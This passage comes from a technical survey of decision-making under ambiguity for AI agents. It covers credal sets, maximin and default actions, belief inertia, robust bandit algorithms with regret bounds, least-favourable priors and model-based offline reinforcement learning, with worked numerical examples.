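Between A and B, only person 1's interests are clear, and they favour A. Similarly, person 2's favour B over C, and person 3's favour C over A. An agent that paid a little for each improvement could end up with the option it started with and less money. Kollin and colleagues answer that a natural extension of bracketing to sequences of choices avoids such losses. They also prefer a version that uses the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear, because the simpler version can select an option that is worse in every state.

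Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing*, offered up to $50,000 for an entry that solved cluelessness or decisively undermined it. In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum reported in *Results* that it had received 76 essays. The judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, gave Vinding a joint second prize but withheld the large prize. They said the entries had not significantly changed their minds. All three had helped develop the case for cluelessness, so their verdict is better evidence that the dispute continues than that the critics are wrong.

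### Retreat to the default

In Vinding's case, an action might do a tiny amount of harm or an enormous amount of good. Maximin is stricter here than maximality. It requires the agent to do nothing, because doing nothing has a value of 0, which is higher than the lowest value in the action's range.

The same thing happens whenever the default has a known value and the set is wide enough. Adding distributions can reduce an option's lower expectation but never raise it. If the default is worth 0 under every distribution, it beats any option with a negative expected value under at least one of them. The worst-case agent in the trap bandit behaved similarly in safe worlds. Mogensen objects that rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it.

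Falling back on a default action is safe only if the default is safe. Suppose an agent controls the gates of a dam during heavy rain, and its default is to keep them shut. Opening them floods some fields, with expected damage between 5 and 12. Keeping them shut does no damage if the dam holds and 100 if it bursts. The designers thought less carefully about the dam than about the fields, and the models in their set give a burst a probability between 0 and 0.05. The worst-case expected damage is therefore 12 for opening the gates and 5 for keeping them shut, so the agent keeps them shut. If the probability of a burst is really 0.2, the expected damage from this choice is 20.

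If the set had been widened to allow any chance from 0 to 0.2, the agent would have opened the gates, because the extra distributions would have made inaction look worse. Designers who want a cautious agent therefore have to model the dangers of doing nothing as carefully as the dangers of acting. An agent may also be able to call a human operator, but this helps only if someone can answer before the dam bursts.

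### Robots that freeze in crowds

Robots that move among people have had this problem in practice. A pedestrian who walks at up to 1.5 metres per second can be anywhere within 3 metres of where they started after two seconds. If a planner allows for every direction, one person can block a corridor 5 metres wide, so the planner finds no safe path and the robot stops.

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, called this the freezing robot problem. Earlier engineers had tried to solve it by predicting each pedestrian's path more precisely or by limiting how much uncertainty the planner took into account. Trautman and Krause argued that neither approach addressed the main cause. In a dense crowd, a robot could freeze even if it predicted each person's path perfectly, because the gaps between those paths would be too narrow. People get through crowds by making room for one another,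 which the planners had not taken into account.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2015) reported 488 test runs among real people in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. Their planner modelled how the robot and the pedestrians would adjust to each other. A version that also allowed for uncertainty about where people were heading performed about as well as human operators steering the robot remotely, at densities approaching 0.8 people per square metre. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A common type of planner that reacts only to nearby obstacles was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

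These planners used probability distributions rather than credal sets, so freezing can happen without sets. The same remedy also applies to sets. Designers could replace a set in which pedestrians may do anything with one in which they react to the robot within certain limits. The narrower set would rule out many collisions that the planner had been guarding against, but it wouldn't cover a pedestrian who was looking at a phone and didn't react.

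### Sets that never learn

An agent can also fail to act because its worst case never improves. Suppose the distributions in its set assign a hypothesis every probability strictly between 0 and 1, and the agent then sees evidence that favours the hypothesis by a million to one. A distribution that started at 0.5 is now almost certain of the hypothesis. One that started at about one in a million is now at 0.5, and one that started at one in a trillion is now at about one in a million. Every distribution now gives the hypothesis a higher probability, but together they still cover every value between 0 and 1. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

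Coin flips show what causes it. A Beta prior is a standard kind of distribution over a coin's chance of heads. It has a starting estimate t and a strength s, which works like a number of imaginary earlier flips. After h heads in n real flips, the estimate for the next flip is

(s × t + h) / (s + n).

With a Beta prior of mean t = 0.5 and strength s = 2, seven heads in ten flips raise the estimate to 8/12, or 0.667. With t = 0.1 and s = 1,000,000, the same flips raise it only from 0.1 to about 0.100006. The estimate from any single Beta prior eventually approaches the true frequency, but the set of all Beta priors includes priors with arbitrarily large s. However many flips the agent sees, for any starting estimate the set contains a prior whose estimate has barely moved. The interval of estimates therefore stays (0, 1), and a ticket that pays 10 on heads always has a lower expectation of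 0.

Vallinder proves in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that removing the priors with extreme starting estimates doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the agent keeps only priors whose starting estimates lie between 0.2 and 0.8, and then sees 500 heads in 1,000 flips. A prior with t = 0.24 and s = 25,000 now gives heads a probability of exactly 0.25. Similar priors cover every other value between 0.2 and 0.8, so the range never narrows.

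### Limiting how stubborn a prior can be

Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that extreme estimates were never the trouble. The agent can keep every starting estimate between 0 and 1 if it limits the strength. The statistician Peter Walley had developed this approach, and in the case of a coin it gives the range

h / (n + s) to (h + s) / (n + s).

| Flips | Heads | Range with s = 2 | Range with s = 10 | Range with all Beta priors |
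|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.583 to 0.75 | 0.35 to 0.85 | 0 to 1 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.686 to 0.706 | 0.636 to 0.727 | 0 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.699 to 0.701 | 0.693 to 0.703 | 0 to 1 |

An agent can therefore start with no opinion about the next flip and still learn quickly. But somebody has to choose s, and the choice can affect what the agent does. Suppose a ticket costs 5 and pays 10 on heads. A maximin agent with s = 2 buys it after seven heads in ten flips. With s = 10, it waits until about the 25th flip if heads keep coming up 70% of the time. Bradley thinks s can reasonably reflect how much risk an agent is willing to take with its beliefs.

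An agent with a single Beta prior would have to choose t as well as s. A puzzle about a box factory, which Bradley takes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, shows why avoiding the choice of t is useful. The factory makes cubic boxes with sides of up to 2 metres. If the agent divides the range of lengths into two equal bands, it may give a small box, with sides of up to 1 metre, a probability of 1/2. If it divides the range of face areas, 0 to 4 square metres, into four equal bands, it may give the same small box a probability of 1/4. With s = 2, after seven small boxes in ten, the two single priors give probabilities of 0.667 and 0.625 that the next box is small. Walley's set gives 0.583 to 0.75 whether the agent uses length or area.

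The fixed-strength set still contains assumptions. In every model in the set, the order of the flips is irrelevant, and the probability of one head and one tail in the next two flips is at most 1/2. An agent that knew nothing about the process would have no grounds for either assumption.

Vallinder thinks this is a serious problem for anyone who adopted sets to avoid going beyond the evidence. If the agent must include every prior that its evidence doesn't rule out, it has to start with the widest possible range of probabilities for every claim that could be true or false. Knowing the objective chance of an event would narrow the range, but the agent can't learn that chance from frequencies, for the reason given in the coin example. It could infer the chance from a coin's symmetry only if it already trusted a theory on which the time of day makes no difference. It could defer to an expert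 only if it already had some confidence that the person was an expert. Vallinder concludes that such an agent would stay completely undecided about every claim that its evidence didn't logically settle.

The philosopher James Joyce accepts inertia for the coin, arguing that someone who knows nothing about its bias also doesn't know how to learn from its flips. Few people would accept it for every question. *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, by Xu (2025), adds that inertia can make an agent's beliefs depend on whether it thought of a possibility before or after receiving the evidence.

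Other replies change the set of priors or the update rule. In *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, Moss (2020) puts conditions on the set as a whole, although Bradley notes that limiting each prior's strength is enough in the coin example. *Evidentialism, inertia, and imprecise probability* finds that the philosopher Henry Kyburg's system, in which Bayesian updating is only a special case, avoids inertia in a very broad range of circumstances.

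An agent could also discard any prior that gave the latest evidence too low a probability. Vallinder warns that the order of the evidence can then matter. Suppose a prior gives one report a probability of 0.5, another a probability of 0.3, and both together a probability of 0.05. With a cut-off of 0.15, the agent discards the prior if the 0.5 report comes first, because the other report then has a probability of 0.1. If the reports come in the opposite order, their probabilities are 0.3 and about 0.17, so the agent keeps the prior. Löhr and colleagues avoid this problem by using a relative-likelihood rule that considers all the data together, but somebody still has to choose its threshold.

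### What a narrower set can fix

In the coin example, limiting the strength of the priors prevents inertia without removing the agent's initial ambiguity. Using a set of priors therefore doesn't cause inertia by itself. Inertia arises when the set includes arbitrarily strong priors.

Any set with more than one distribution leaves some indecision. If the probability of an event lies between 0.49 and 0.51, a ticket that pays 10 on it is worth between 4.90 and 5.10. At prices in between, the permissive rules allow the agent to buy or refuse, and a maximin agent refuses. This would hardly matter in most decisions. But when extinction is at stake, a difference of one part in ten quadrillion can reverse the ranking of the charities, so even a far narrower set leaves the choice between them open. A single prior would settle the choice, but the result would depend on the sixteenth decimal place of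 a guess.

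## Can an agent learn when each hypothesis is itself a set?

If a credal set contains priors that update arbitrarily slowly, no amount of evidence will narrow the agent's estimates. One way to avoid this is to give the agent many credal sets and let it learn which one describes its world. Each set is a hypothesis that fixes some facts and leaves the rest open. The agent learns the fixed facts from data and plans for the worst case over whatever the hypothesis leaves open.

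Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the example of a program that sets a city's traffic lights each day. One road leads from a neighbourhood to the beach, another leads from the same neighbourhood to the cinema, and a third crosses both. Residents make a steady number of leisure trips on average, but the split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. A hypothesis specifies the average number of leisure trips and the average number of trips on the crossing road, but allows any split between beach and cinema.

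Suppose the true averages are 800 leisure trips and 400 crossing trips a day, and the lights have a one-minute cycle. A driver whose light is red for a fraction b of the cycle waits b²/2 minutes on average, because the chance of meeting a red light is b and the average wait at a red light is b/2 minutes. If every light is red half the time, the leisure drivers wait a total of 100 minutes a day wherever they go, and the crossing drivers, who pass both junctions, wait another 100. Any other setting has a worst case of more than 200 minutes. For example, if the beach road had the longer red light, all the leisure drivers might go to the beach.

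### The robust bandit, round by round

Kosoy called such problems imprecise bandits, and later papers call them robust bandits. Before play starts, an adversary picks the true hypothesis h* from a class that the agent knows. The hypothesis assigns a credal set over outcomes to every arm. Each round t then has four steps:

1. The agent picks an arm x_t.
2. The adversary picks a distribution P_t from h*(x_t), the credal set for that arm.
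3. Chance draws an outcome y_t from P_t, and the agent sees it.
4. The agent receives the reward r(x_t, y_t), where r is a function it knows.

In the traffic example, an arm is a day's light settings, the outcome is the number of trips on each road, and the reward is minus the total waiting time. The adversary can choose differently every day and respond to everything the agent has done.

The value of a hypothesis h is the best worst case that an agent could guarantee if it knew h:

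V_h = max over x of min over P in h(x) of E_P[r(x, y)].

Writing V* for the value of the true hypothesis, the regret over T rounds is

R_T = T V* − E[Σ_t r(x_t, y_t)].

The agent learns if its regret grows more slowly than T, whichever hypothesis is true and whatever the adversary does.

This benchmark is weaker than the best policy for the actual environment. In the traffic example, V* is −200. Suppose everyone goes to the beach every day. The best policy would then keep the beach light red for a third of the cycle and the crossing road at the cinema junction green almost all the time, and the total wait would be about 133 minutes. A program that always used the half-and-half setting would have zero regret, even though its drivers would wait 50% longer.

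An agent can reach V* without predicting the part of the world that its hypotheses leave unspecified. To match the best policy for the actual environment, it would have to predict that part, which may follow no pattern it could learn.

### Optimism between hypotheses, pessimism inside them

The benchmark becomes more demanding when the class includes narrow hypotheses. In the interval bandit, the worst-case agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees 0.4 per pull. Its designers could add the hypothesis that the probabilities are always exactly 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second. Both figures lie inside the original hypothesis's intervals, so if the narrow hypothesis is true, the original wide one is too. But under the narrow hypothesis, pulling the first arm guarantees 0.7 per pull, so an agent with low regret under both hypotheses must earn close to 0.7 when the narrow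 one is true.

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) make the same point more generally. A learner with low regret under every hypothesis earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

An agent can do this by being optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about everything that hypothesis leaves open. Among the hypotheses that the data have not ruled out, it acts on the one with the highest guaranteed value. In the interval bandit, it pulls the first arm while that arm's average stays near 0.7. If the average settles at 0.5, the agent drops the narrow hypothesis and moves to the second arm. It loses little reward in the trial, because it keeps the narrow hypothesis only while it earns about as much as that hypothesis guarantees.

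Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, takes the most favourable hypothesis not yet ruled out and plays the arm with the best worst case under it. It keeps playing that arm until the average outcome can rule out a good part of the hypothesis class, and then chooses again. In the traffic example and similar problems, its regret is of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The regret grows only logarithmically if every hypothesis that could mislead the agent predicts average outcomes at least some fixed distance from the true ones. But for a repeated game in which each player has three options, the logarithm is multiplied by about 255,000, so the improved guarantee helps only in extremely long runs.

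These results require each hypothesis to fix some averages exactly, as "800 leisure trips" does. Kosoy shows that learning can be much slower if each hypothesis only restricts the average outcome to one side of a boundary. In one such family, the agent has infinitely many arms and the boundary can face any direction in D dimensions. The regret can then be of order T^((D−3)/(D−1)), which is T^0.8 for D = 11 and T^0.98 for D = 101.

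The permitted averages must also not lie too close to the edge of what is possible. Suppose outcomes are points in a disc of radius 1, the permitted averages form a horizontal line across it, and the reward is the horizontal coordinate. If the agent underestimates the line's height by 0.019, its estimate of the worst-case reward is wrong by 0.0002 when the true height is 0.019, but by 0.15 when the true height is 0.999.

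### Agnostic and adversarial learning

Learning theorists had other ways to handle a world outside the agent's models. One is agnostic learning, in which the agent assumes nothing about its environment and tries to do as well as the best strategy in some class. Kosoy and Pathak point out that, for bandits, regret grows with the square root of the number of strategies, so a class of a million strategies multiplies regret by a thousand. For infinite classes, the goal is often impossible.

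In an adversarial bandit, the rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round, and the agent competes with the best single arm in hindsight. Standard algorithms have regret of order √(KT) with K arms and T rounds. They also have low regret against V*, so a robust bandit with only a few arms, like the interval bandit, needs no new method. With infinitely many arms, adversarial guarantees require the reward to depend on the arm in a regular way, such as linearly. That assumption fails if drivers abruptly change their plans when a red light lasts longer than some threshold. Kosoy requires only that the set of possible outcome distributions depend on the arm in a regular way.

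Adversarial learning is harder when each round has several steps. *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making* (2022) shows that it stays tractable for several kinds of bandit but becomes exponentially harder for finite Markov decision processes (MDPs). The difference depends on whether a mixture of two models is a model of the same kind. A mixture of two bandits is another bandit, whose arms have averaged rewards. But if an opponent switches between two MDPs from one episode to the next, the agent can't rely on the current state alone, because earlier steps in the episode give evidence about which MDP it is in.

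Appel and Kosoy avoid this difficulty by measuring regret against V*. They treat a policy for a whole episode as one arm and everything that happens in the episode as its outcome. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, they prove a regret bound of order H√(S³AT), again ignoring logarithmic factors. An earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). With 20 states and two actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound falls below 0.1 per step after 1.6 million episodes. Appel and Kosoy did not try to make their algorithm fast, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T in this setting.

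### An ellipsoid that grows

Kosoy and Pathak found a fast learner for a simpler problem with no states. The arms and the outcomes are points in two balls, and the reward is a weighted sum of their coordinates. A hypothesis is a set of linear equations,

C y + B x + d = 0,

that the average outcome y must satisfy when the agent plays arm x. The agent doesn't know B, C or d.

Their simpler learner divides the T rounds into blocks of n rounds. It keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, which represents the combinations of arm and average outcome that it has reason to consider possible. The ellipsoid starts out tiny. Each block has four steps:

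1. If the ellipsoid contains no possible outcome for some arm, the agent picks that arm.
2. Otherwise, the agent finds the lowest reward that each arm could give according to the ellipsoid, and picks the arm for which this is highest.
3. It plays the arm n times and averages the outcomes.
4. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, the agent stretches the ellipsoid to include it.

The traffic problem doesn't quite fit this form, because its reward multiplies the light settings by the traffic, but it shows how the method works. Suppose the program has learned both totals but has only seen days when everyone went to the beach. It treats that as the only possible outcome, so it chooses the lights that would make the total wait 133 minutes. If everyone then goes to the cinema, the total wait is 489 minutes. The program adds this outcome and every split between beach and cinema to what it considers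 possible, and uses the half-and-half setting from then on. If nobody ever goes to the cinema, the program never learns that they could, but its lights still keep the total wait at 133 minutes.

The agent is pessimistic in that it judges each arm by the worst outcome inside its ellipsoid. But it is also optimistic, because the ellipsoid leaves out outcomes it has not yet seen, so each arm's worst case may be worse than it looks.

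The regret comes from two kinds of block. When the average falls inside the ellipsoid, the agent has earned at least what it expected from the worst case, which is at least V* minus an error of about 1/√n per round from noise. There are at most T/n such blocks, so together they add about T/√n to the regret. When the average falls outside, the agent may have lost a fixed amount in every round of the block. But each stretch increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so there are only about log n of these blocks, and they add about n log n in total. Setting n = T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million rounds, balances the two totals and gives regret of order T^(2/3), apart from logarithms.

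### Regret of order √T in polynomial time

The simpler learner wastes time because it finishes a block even when the outcomes are already far from anything it considered possible. Kosoy and Pathak's faster learner has no fixed block length. It considers every outcome in the ball, but adds a penalty for outcomes far from those it has seen, much as variational preferences penalise implausible distributions. An arm's score is

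U(x) = min over y of [r(x, y) + λ p(x, y)],

where p(x, y) is the squared distance from the ellipsoid's centre, on a scale that makes it 1 at the surface.

The agent plays the arm with the highest score and recalculates the average outcome after every round. After m rounds with average ȳ, it ends the block and stretches the ellipsoid if m × p(x, ȳ) is at least 1. A surprising average therefore ends the block within a few rounds; otherwise the block continues. There are only about log T blocks, each of which adds about λ to the regret, and noise adds about 1/λ per round. The total regret is about λ log T + T/λ, so setting λ = √T gives regret of order √T. For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 1,000 instead of the 10,000 given by T^(2/3). Kosoy and Pathak proved most of the T^(2/3) result themselves, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved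 it to √T.

To pick an arm, the agent has to find the highest of many worst cases. Finding each worst case is a convex minimisation, so Kosoy and Pathak can rewrite it as a maximisation. The whole task then becomes a single quadratic problem with six constraints, however many dimensions the arms and outcomes have. A known algorithm solves such problems approximately in polynomial time.

No learner can do better than order √T in general, because that lower bound already holds for ordinary linear bandits, the special case in which each arm has one fixed average reward. After T noisy observations, an agent still can't reliably detect a difference of about 1/√T between two arms' average rewards. If it chooses the worse arm in every round, it loses about √T in total reward.

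The constants in the upper bound are large. For a problem with two-dimensional arms, three-dimensional outcomes, rewards from −1 to 1 and the most favourable geometry, the explicit bound drops below the most the agent could lose only after about a trillion rounds. The learner may do far better than its proof guarantees, but Kosoy and Pathak report no experiments.

### Small changes that make learning intractable

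Kosoy and Pathak prove that any one of these changes makes the problem NP-hard:

- The outcomes form a simplex, the shape made up of all probability distributions over a finite list, instead of a ball.
- The arms form a polytope, such as a cube, instead of a ball.
- The arm can change the coefficients that multiply the outcome in the equations, instead of only shifting the equations.

The simplex result matters most in practice because Kosoy uses a simplex to represent any problem with a finite list of outcomes. The hardness arises as the list grows, so short lists may still be manageable.

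In all three cases, the arm with the best worst case is hard to find even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. For the simplex and the polytope, Kosoy and Pathak show that finding it would also solve the NP-hard maximum cut problem, which is to split a network's points into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Learning must then be hard too, because a programmer with a fast learner could simulate the adversary for a known hypothesis, let the learner play against it, and pick at random one of the arms it played. That arm would probably be almost as good as the best one.

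Learning can be hard even when planning is easy. In another of their examples, each hypothesis is that every two points in a particular group of k points in a network are linked. Each arm is a guess at the group, and its reward is the share of pairs in the guess that are linked. An agent that knows the group can choose it and earn 1. An agent that doesn't know it sees the same network every round and has to find a fully linked group of k points, which is NP-hard.

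### Traps and single lives

These guarantees assume that a bad round does limited harm and that the agent can then try something else. In the trap bandit, the worst-case agent was cautious because the safe and risky worlds belonged to the same set. If its designers had made them separate hypotheses, an optimistic learner would have started with the safe one, under which it expects more reward, and kept pulling the arm with the higher reward until the trap went off. One loss of 1,000 in a million pulls adds only 0.001 to its average regret per pull, so the learner could satisfy its guarantee and still cause a catastrophe. Designers therefore have to include in every hypothesis any danger that the agent must not discover by trial.

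Infra-Bayesianism applies the same standard to an agent with one long history instead of repeated rounds. Total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A class of hypotheses is learnable if some family of policies has regret that shrinks to zero under every hypothesis as the agent gives more and more weight to the distant future. If a countable class is learnable, an agent can learn it by giving every hypothesis a positive prior probability and minimising its average regret under that prior. For example, if the average regret is 0.001, the regret under a hypothesis with prior probability 0.01 is at most 0.1.

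Some hypothesis classes with traps are not learnable. Suppose one of two doors leads to a reward at every step and the other locks the agent in an empty room forever, and the agent has one hypothesis for each arrangement. However it chooses, it has at least an even chance of being locked in under one of them. An agent with a single prior over the two arrangements faces the same problem. Appel and Kosoy's bounds avoid it by assuming that every episode starts afresh.

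The class must also contain a true hypothesis, but that hypothesis can be a partial description of the world, which makes this requirement much weaker than realizability. It should also ease the grain-of-truth problem, because an opponent that is itself learning only has to fit one of the partial descriptions. But if the average number of leisure trips drifts from month to month, no fixed pair of averages is true and the traffic program loses its guarantee. Its designers could add the hypothesis that anything may happen, which is always true, but that hypothesis guarantees only the best result the program could secure under every possible traffic pattern.

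## Could one well-chosen prior do the same job?

The traffic program that guards against every split of leisure drivers between beach and cinema sets each light to red half the time. A program with a single prior would choose the same timing if it expected an even split. Many worst-case plans have a matching prior, so designers may wonder whether the agent needs a set of models.

### The prior that matches the worst case

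The minimax theorem, a result from game theory, gives conditions under which a matching prior exists. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, the agent can choose any random mixture π of finitely many plans, and its credal set C is closed and convex. Then

max over π of min over P in C of E_P[π] = min over P in C of max over π of E_P[π].

The left side is the highest expected value the agent can guarantee. The distribution that gives the minimum on the right is the least favourable prior, the one under which the agent's best achievable expected value is lowest.

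Half of the proof is showing that the left side can't exceed the right. For any P in the set, a plan's floor is at most its expected value under P, which is at most the best expected value any plan can achieve under P.

Suppose an agent can choose a sure 4, a bet that pays 10 if H is true, or a bet that pays 10 if H is false, and P(H) is between 0.3 and 0.7. We can plot each option as a point whose coordinates are its expected values when P(H) is 0.3 and when it is 0.7. The bet on H is at (3, 7), the bet against H is at (7, 3) and the sure payment is at (4, 4). By randomising, the agent can reach any point in the triangle between them. The point whose lower coordinate is highest is (5, 5), which the agent reaches by tossing a fair coin to choose between the bets.

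No point in the triangle has both coordinates above 5, since its floor would then be higher than the coin toss's. The triangle and the region above and to the right of (5, 5) are both convex and don't overlap, so a straight line separates them. Here the line is x + y = 10, which weights the two ends of the set equally. Their average, P(H) = 1/2, belongs to the set because the set is convex. Under that prior, no option is worth more than 5. The coin toss is worth at least 5 under every distribution in the set, so it is one of the best options under this prior.

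The agent must be able to randomise, and nature must not be able to react to the result. If the agent can't randomise, maximin selects the sure 4, which isn't best under any prior. Convexity matters less. If P(H) is either 0.3 or 0.7 and never in between, every option's lowest expected payoff stays the same, and the matching prior gives each value an even chance. The set must be closed because the least favourable prior may lie on its boundary. Schervish and colleagues show that if the set isn't closed, comparing options in pairs can fail to identify those that are optimal under some distribution in the set, even when the agent can randomise.

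*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to agents that learn as they act. The proof covers a finite list of Markov decision processes (MDPs) with known rewards and a fixed number of steps, provided the agent may randomise and use its whole history. The best achievable value is a convex function of the prior, so a search for the least favourable prior can't get stuck in a merely local minimum. But evaluating each candidate prior requires finding the best learning policy for it, and the number of learning policies grows exponentially with the number of steps.

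A matching prior doesn't always lead the agent to the maximin plan. At P(H) = 1/2, both bets and the coin toss are worth 5, so a Bayesian agent may bet on H, which has a floor of 3. The same problem arises for the robot if the chance of a worn ramp is 0.5, because the ramp and the long path are then both worth 7. Maximin selects the path, while an agent that randomises to minimise its maximum regret takes the ramp 80% of the time, which limits its regret to 0.32. Both plans are optimal under that prior. The traffic program avoids this problem because an even forecast makes one setting of the lights strictly best.

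### Wald's theorem

In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947), the statistician Abraham Wald proved a more general result about statistical procedures, which are rules that turn data into decisions. Under weak conditions, for any procedure, there is one that is optimal under some prior and does at least as well whatever the truth is. The geometry is similar. If no available plan beats a given plan in every possible world, a line or plane separates the available plans from those that would, and its slope gives a prior.

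Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, concludes that people who follow Wald's approach always choose as if they were maximising expected utility, even if they use Wald's own worst-case rule. Their preferences may still differ from those of someone with a single prior, but their choices don't reveal the difference.

This equivalence covers whole plans that the agent chooses in advance, but it can fail once the agent knows part of the situation. In 1992, James Dow and Sérgio Werlang showed that a trader who dislikes ambiguity may neither buy nor sell over a wide range of known prices, which no trader with a single prior would do. In *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (2020), Greinecker and Kuzmics find that the difference disappears if traders use limit orders, which commit them to buy or sell at certain prices before they know the market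 price. A trader with one prior might then stay out of the market because it expects the price to reflect what the asset is worth.

In the two-step urn, if a yellow ball pays 10, an agent with a matching prior gets the same floor of 6.67 as the infra-Bayesian agent, but needs only Bayes' rule. It gives red a probability of 0.5 and plans to bet on red, which has an expected value of 6.67 compared with 5 for black. After learning that the ball isn't yellow, it raises the probability of red to 0.6 and bets on red as planned.

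If yellow pays nothing, however, the same prior leads the agent to bet on red, which has a floor of 0. To get the best floor, 3.33, the agent needs a prior that gives red a probability of at most 1/3. The right prior therefore depends on what a yellow ball pays, even though that payoff doesn't affect how many red balls are in the urn.

### A prior that moves with the payoffs

In the three-option example, too, the agent has the same evidence about H in every row below, and P(H) may be anything from 0.3 to 0.7.

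| Menu | Least favourable P(H) | Guaranteed value | Maximin plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 4, both bets pay 10 | 1/2 | 5 | Toss a fair coin between the bets |
| Sure 4, bet on H pays 20 | 1/3 | 6.67 | Bet on H one-third of the time, against it otherwise |
| Sure 4, bet on H pays 30 | 0.3 | 9 | Bet on H |
| Sure 6, both bets pay 10 | Anything from 0.4 to 0.6 | 6 | Take the sure 6 |
| Sure 4, no bet against H | Anything from 0.3 to 0.4 | 4 | Take the sure 4 |

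When the bet on H pays 20, it is worth 20p and the bet against H is worth 10(1 − p). The value of the better bet is lowest when the two are equal, at p = 1/3. Raising the prize has therefore moved the prior from 1/2 to 1/3 without any new evidence about H.

Defenders of single priors can accept this. On their view, designers may use a set to choose the prior they install, and the agent then has all the advantages of a single prior. It keeps its plans, never refuses free information and needs no special update rule. If two agents always act alike, it hardly matters whether one of them stores a set.

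Defenders of sets reply that a number that changes with the prizes isn't a belief about the world. If an operator asked the agent how likely H was, the answer would depend on what the agent stood to win. The designers also need the set to find the prior, and they must repeat the calculation for every new task. Nehring accepts that robust choices depend on the menu, but says that if theorists insist on consistent choices, aversion to ambiguity is only a "semi-rational" response.

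Whether one prior is enough depends on how the designers will use the agent. For one task that they can specify completely in advance, a well-chosen prior may be all the agent needs. An agent that takes on new tasks can keep the same set, but would need a new prior for each task. Even with a set, though, a maximin agent has to change its plan for one task when it takes on another. Suppose it faces the first two menus in the table together, with the same H. Solving them one at a time guarantees 5 + 6.67 = 11.67. If the agent instead bets against H in the first and bets on H two-thirds of the time in the second, it guarantees 13.33.

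### Averaging over several models

In medicine, planners often have a few competing models, each from a different study. In *Multi-model Markov Decision Processes*, Steimle, Kaufman and Denton (2019) give each model a weight and look for the single policy with the highest weighted average value. They apply the method to blood pressure and cholesterol treatment, where published models of cardiovascular risk conflict. Finding the best policy is at least NP-hard.

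Averaging a policy's results over several models is different from planning with one averaged model. Suppose the machine's chance of breaking at each bold step is fixed at either 0.05 or 0.2, with equal probability. Running boldly is worth 13.79 in the first case and 7.14 in the second, an average of 10.47, which beats the 10 from running cautiously. A planner that first averages the two chances gets 0.125, values bold running at 9.41 and chooses caution. The averaged model leaves out the possibility that the machine is sturdy and will keep producing for a long time.

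In *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models*, Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues (2021) compared averaging with maximin, minimax regret and a rule that maximises a chosen percentile. They used 30 versions of a machine-maintenance problem with four states, four actions, four decisions in sequence and 20 models. The choice of rule mattered little when the models were similar but much more when they differed widely, and in that case planning with one averaged model could give poor results.

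Their policies could neither randomise nor learn from experience, so the minimax theorem doesn't apply, and the policy that does best in the worst case may not be optimal under any weighting of the models. The test problems were also tiny. Given up to five minutes per problem, their best algorithm solved 409 of 480 to within 1%, while the standard method solved 50.

### Learning with one prior

An agent that can learn by acting has a stronger case for a single prior. Posterior sampling is Thompson sampling for MDPs, with a new draw from the posterior before each episode. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with any prior, its average regret over K episodes is at most of order

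√(S A H³ K),

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with K. Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode. No algorithm can do better in general. Earlier proofs with comparably strong bounds required parts of the prior to be independent, whereas this one allows any correlations between rewards and transitions.

With 20 states, two actions, ten steps and a million episodes, the formula gives a regret bound of 0.02 per step, ignoring constants and logarithms. But this bounds the average regret over the agent's prior. In a world with a prior probability of 0.001, the bound allows regret 1,000 times larger, so it guarantees nothing there. If the designers chose a poor prior, the regret would also be averaged over the wrong worlds.

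Kleine Buening and colleagues address this by looking for the prior that makes regret highest. They use regret because an unrestricted search for the lowest expected reward could select a prior under which every reward is zero and all policies are equally good. They found that the resulting policies were more robust than those based on a uniform prior.

### Planning from recorded data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from a fixed set of recordings without trying any actions itself. Most methods penalise actions that the recordings don't cover, which approximates planning for the worst model that fits the data.

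*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian alternative called NEUBAY. It trains 100 neural network models on the recordings, treats them as equally likely and looks for the policy with the highest average reward across them. The policy has a memory, so after deployment it can work out which model fits its surroundings.

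A two-armed bandit shows how NEUBAY differs from a conservative agent. The recordings cover only the first arm, which gives a reward of 1 half the time. A conservative agent with a large enough penalty never tries the second arm. NEUBAY's approach tries it briefly and then settles on the better arm. If the second arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.2, ten trial pulls earn 3 less on average than ten pulls of the first. If the probability is 0.8, an agent that tries the second arm and stays with it earns 30 more on average over 100 pulls.

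Ni and colleagues then tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets of simulated robots that run, handle objects or navigate mazes. The scores are normalised averages, and higher is better. For the last two benchmarks, the comparison is with the best rival that also learns a model of the environment.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
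| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (a robot hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

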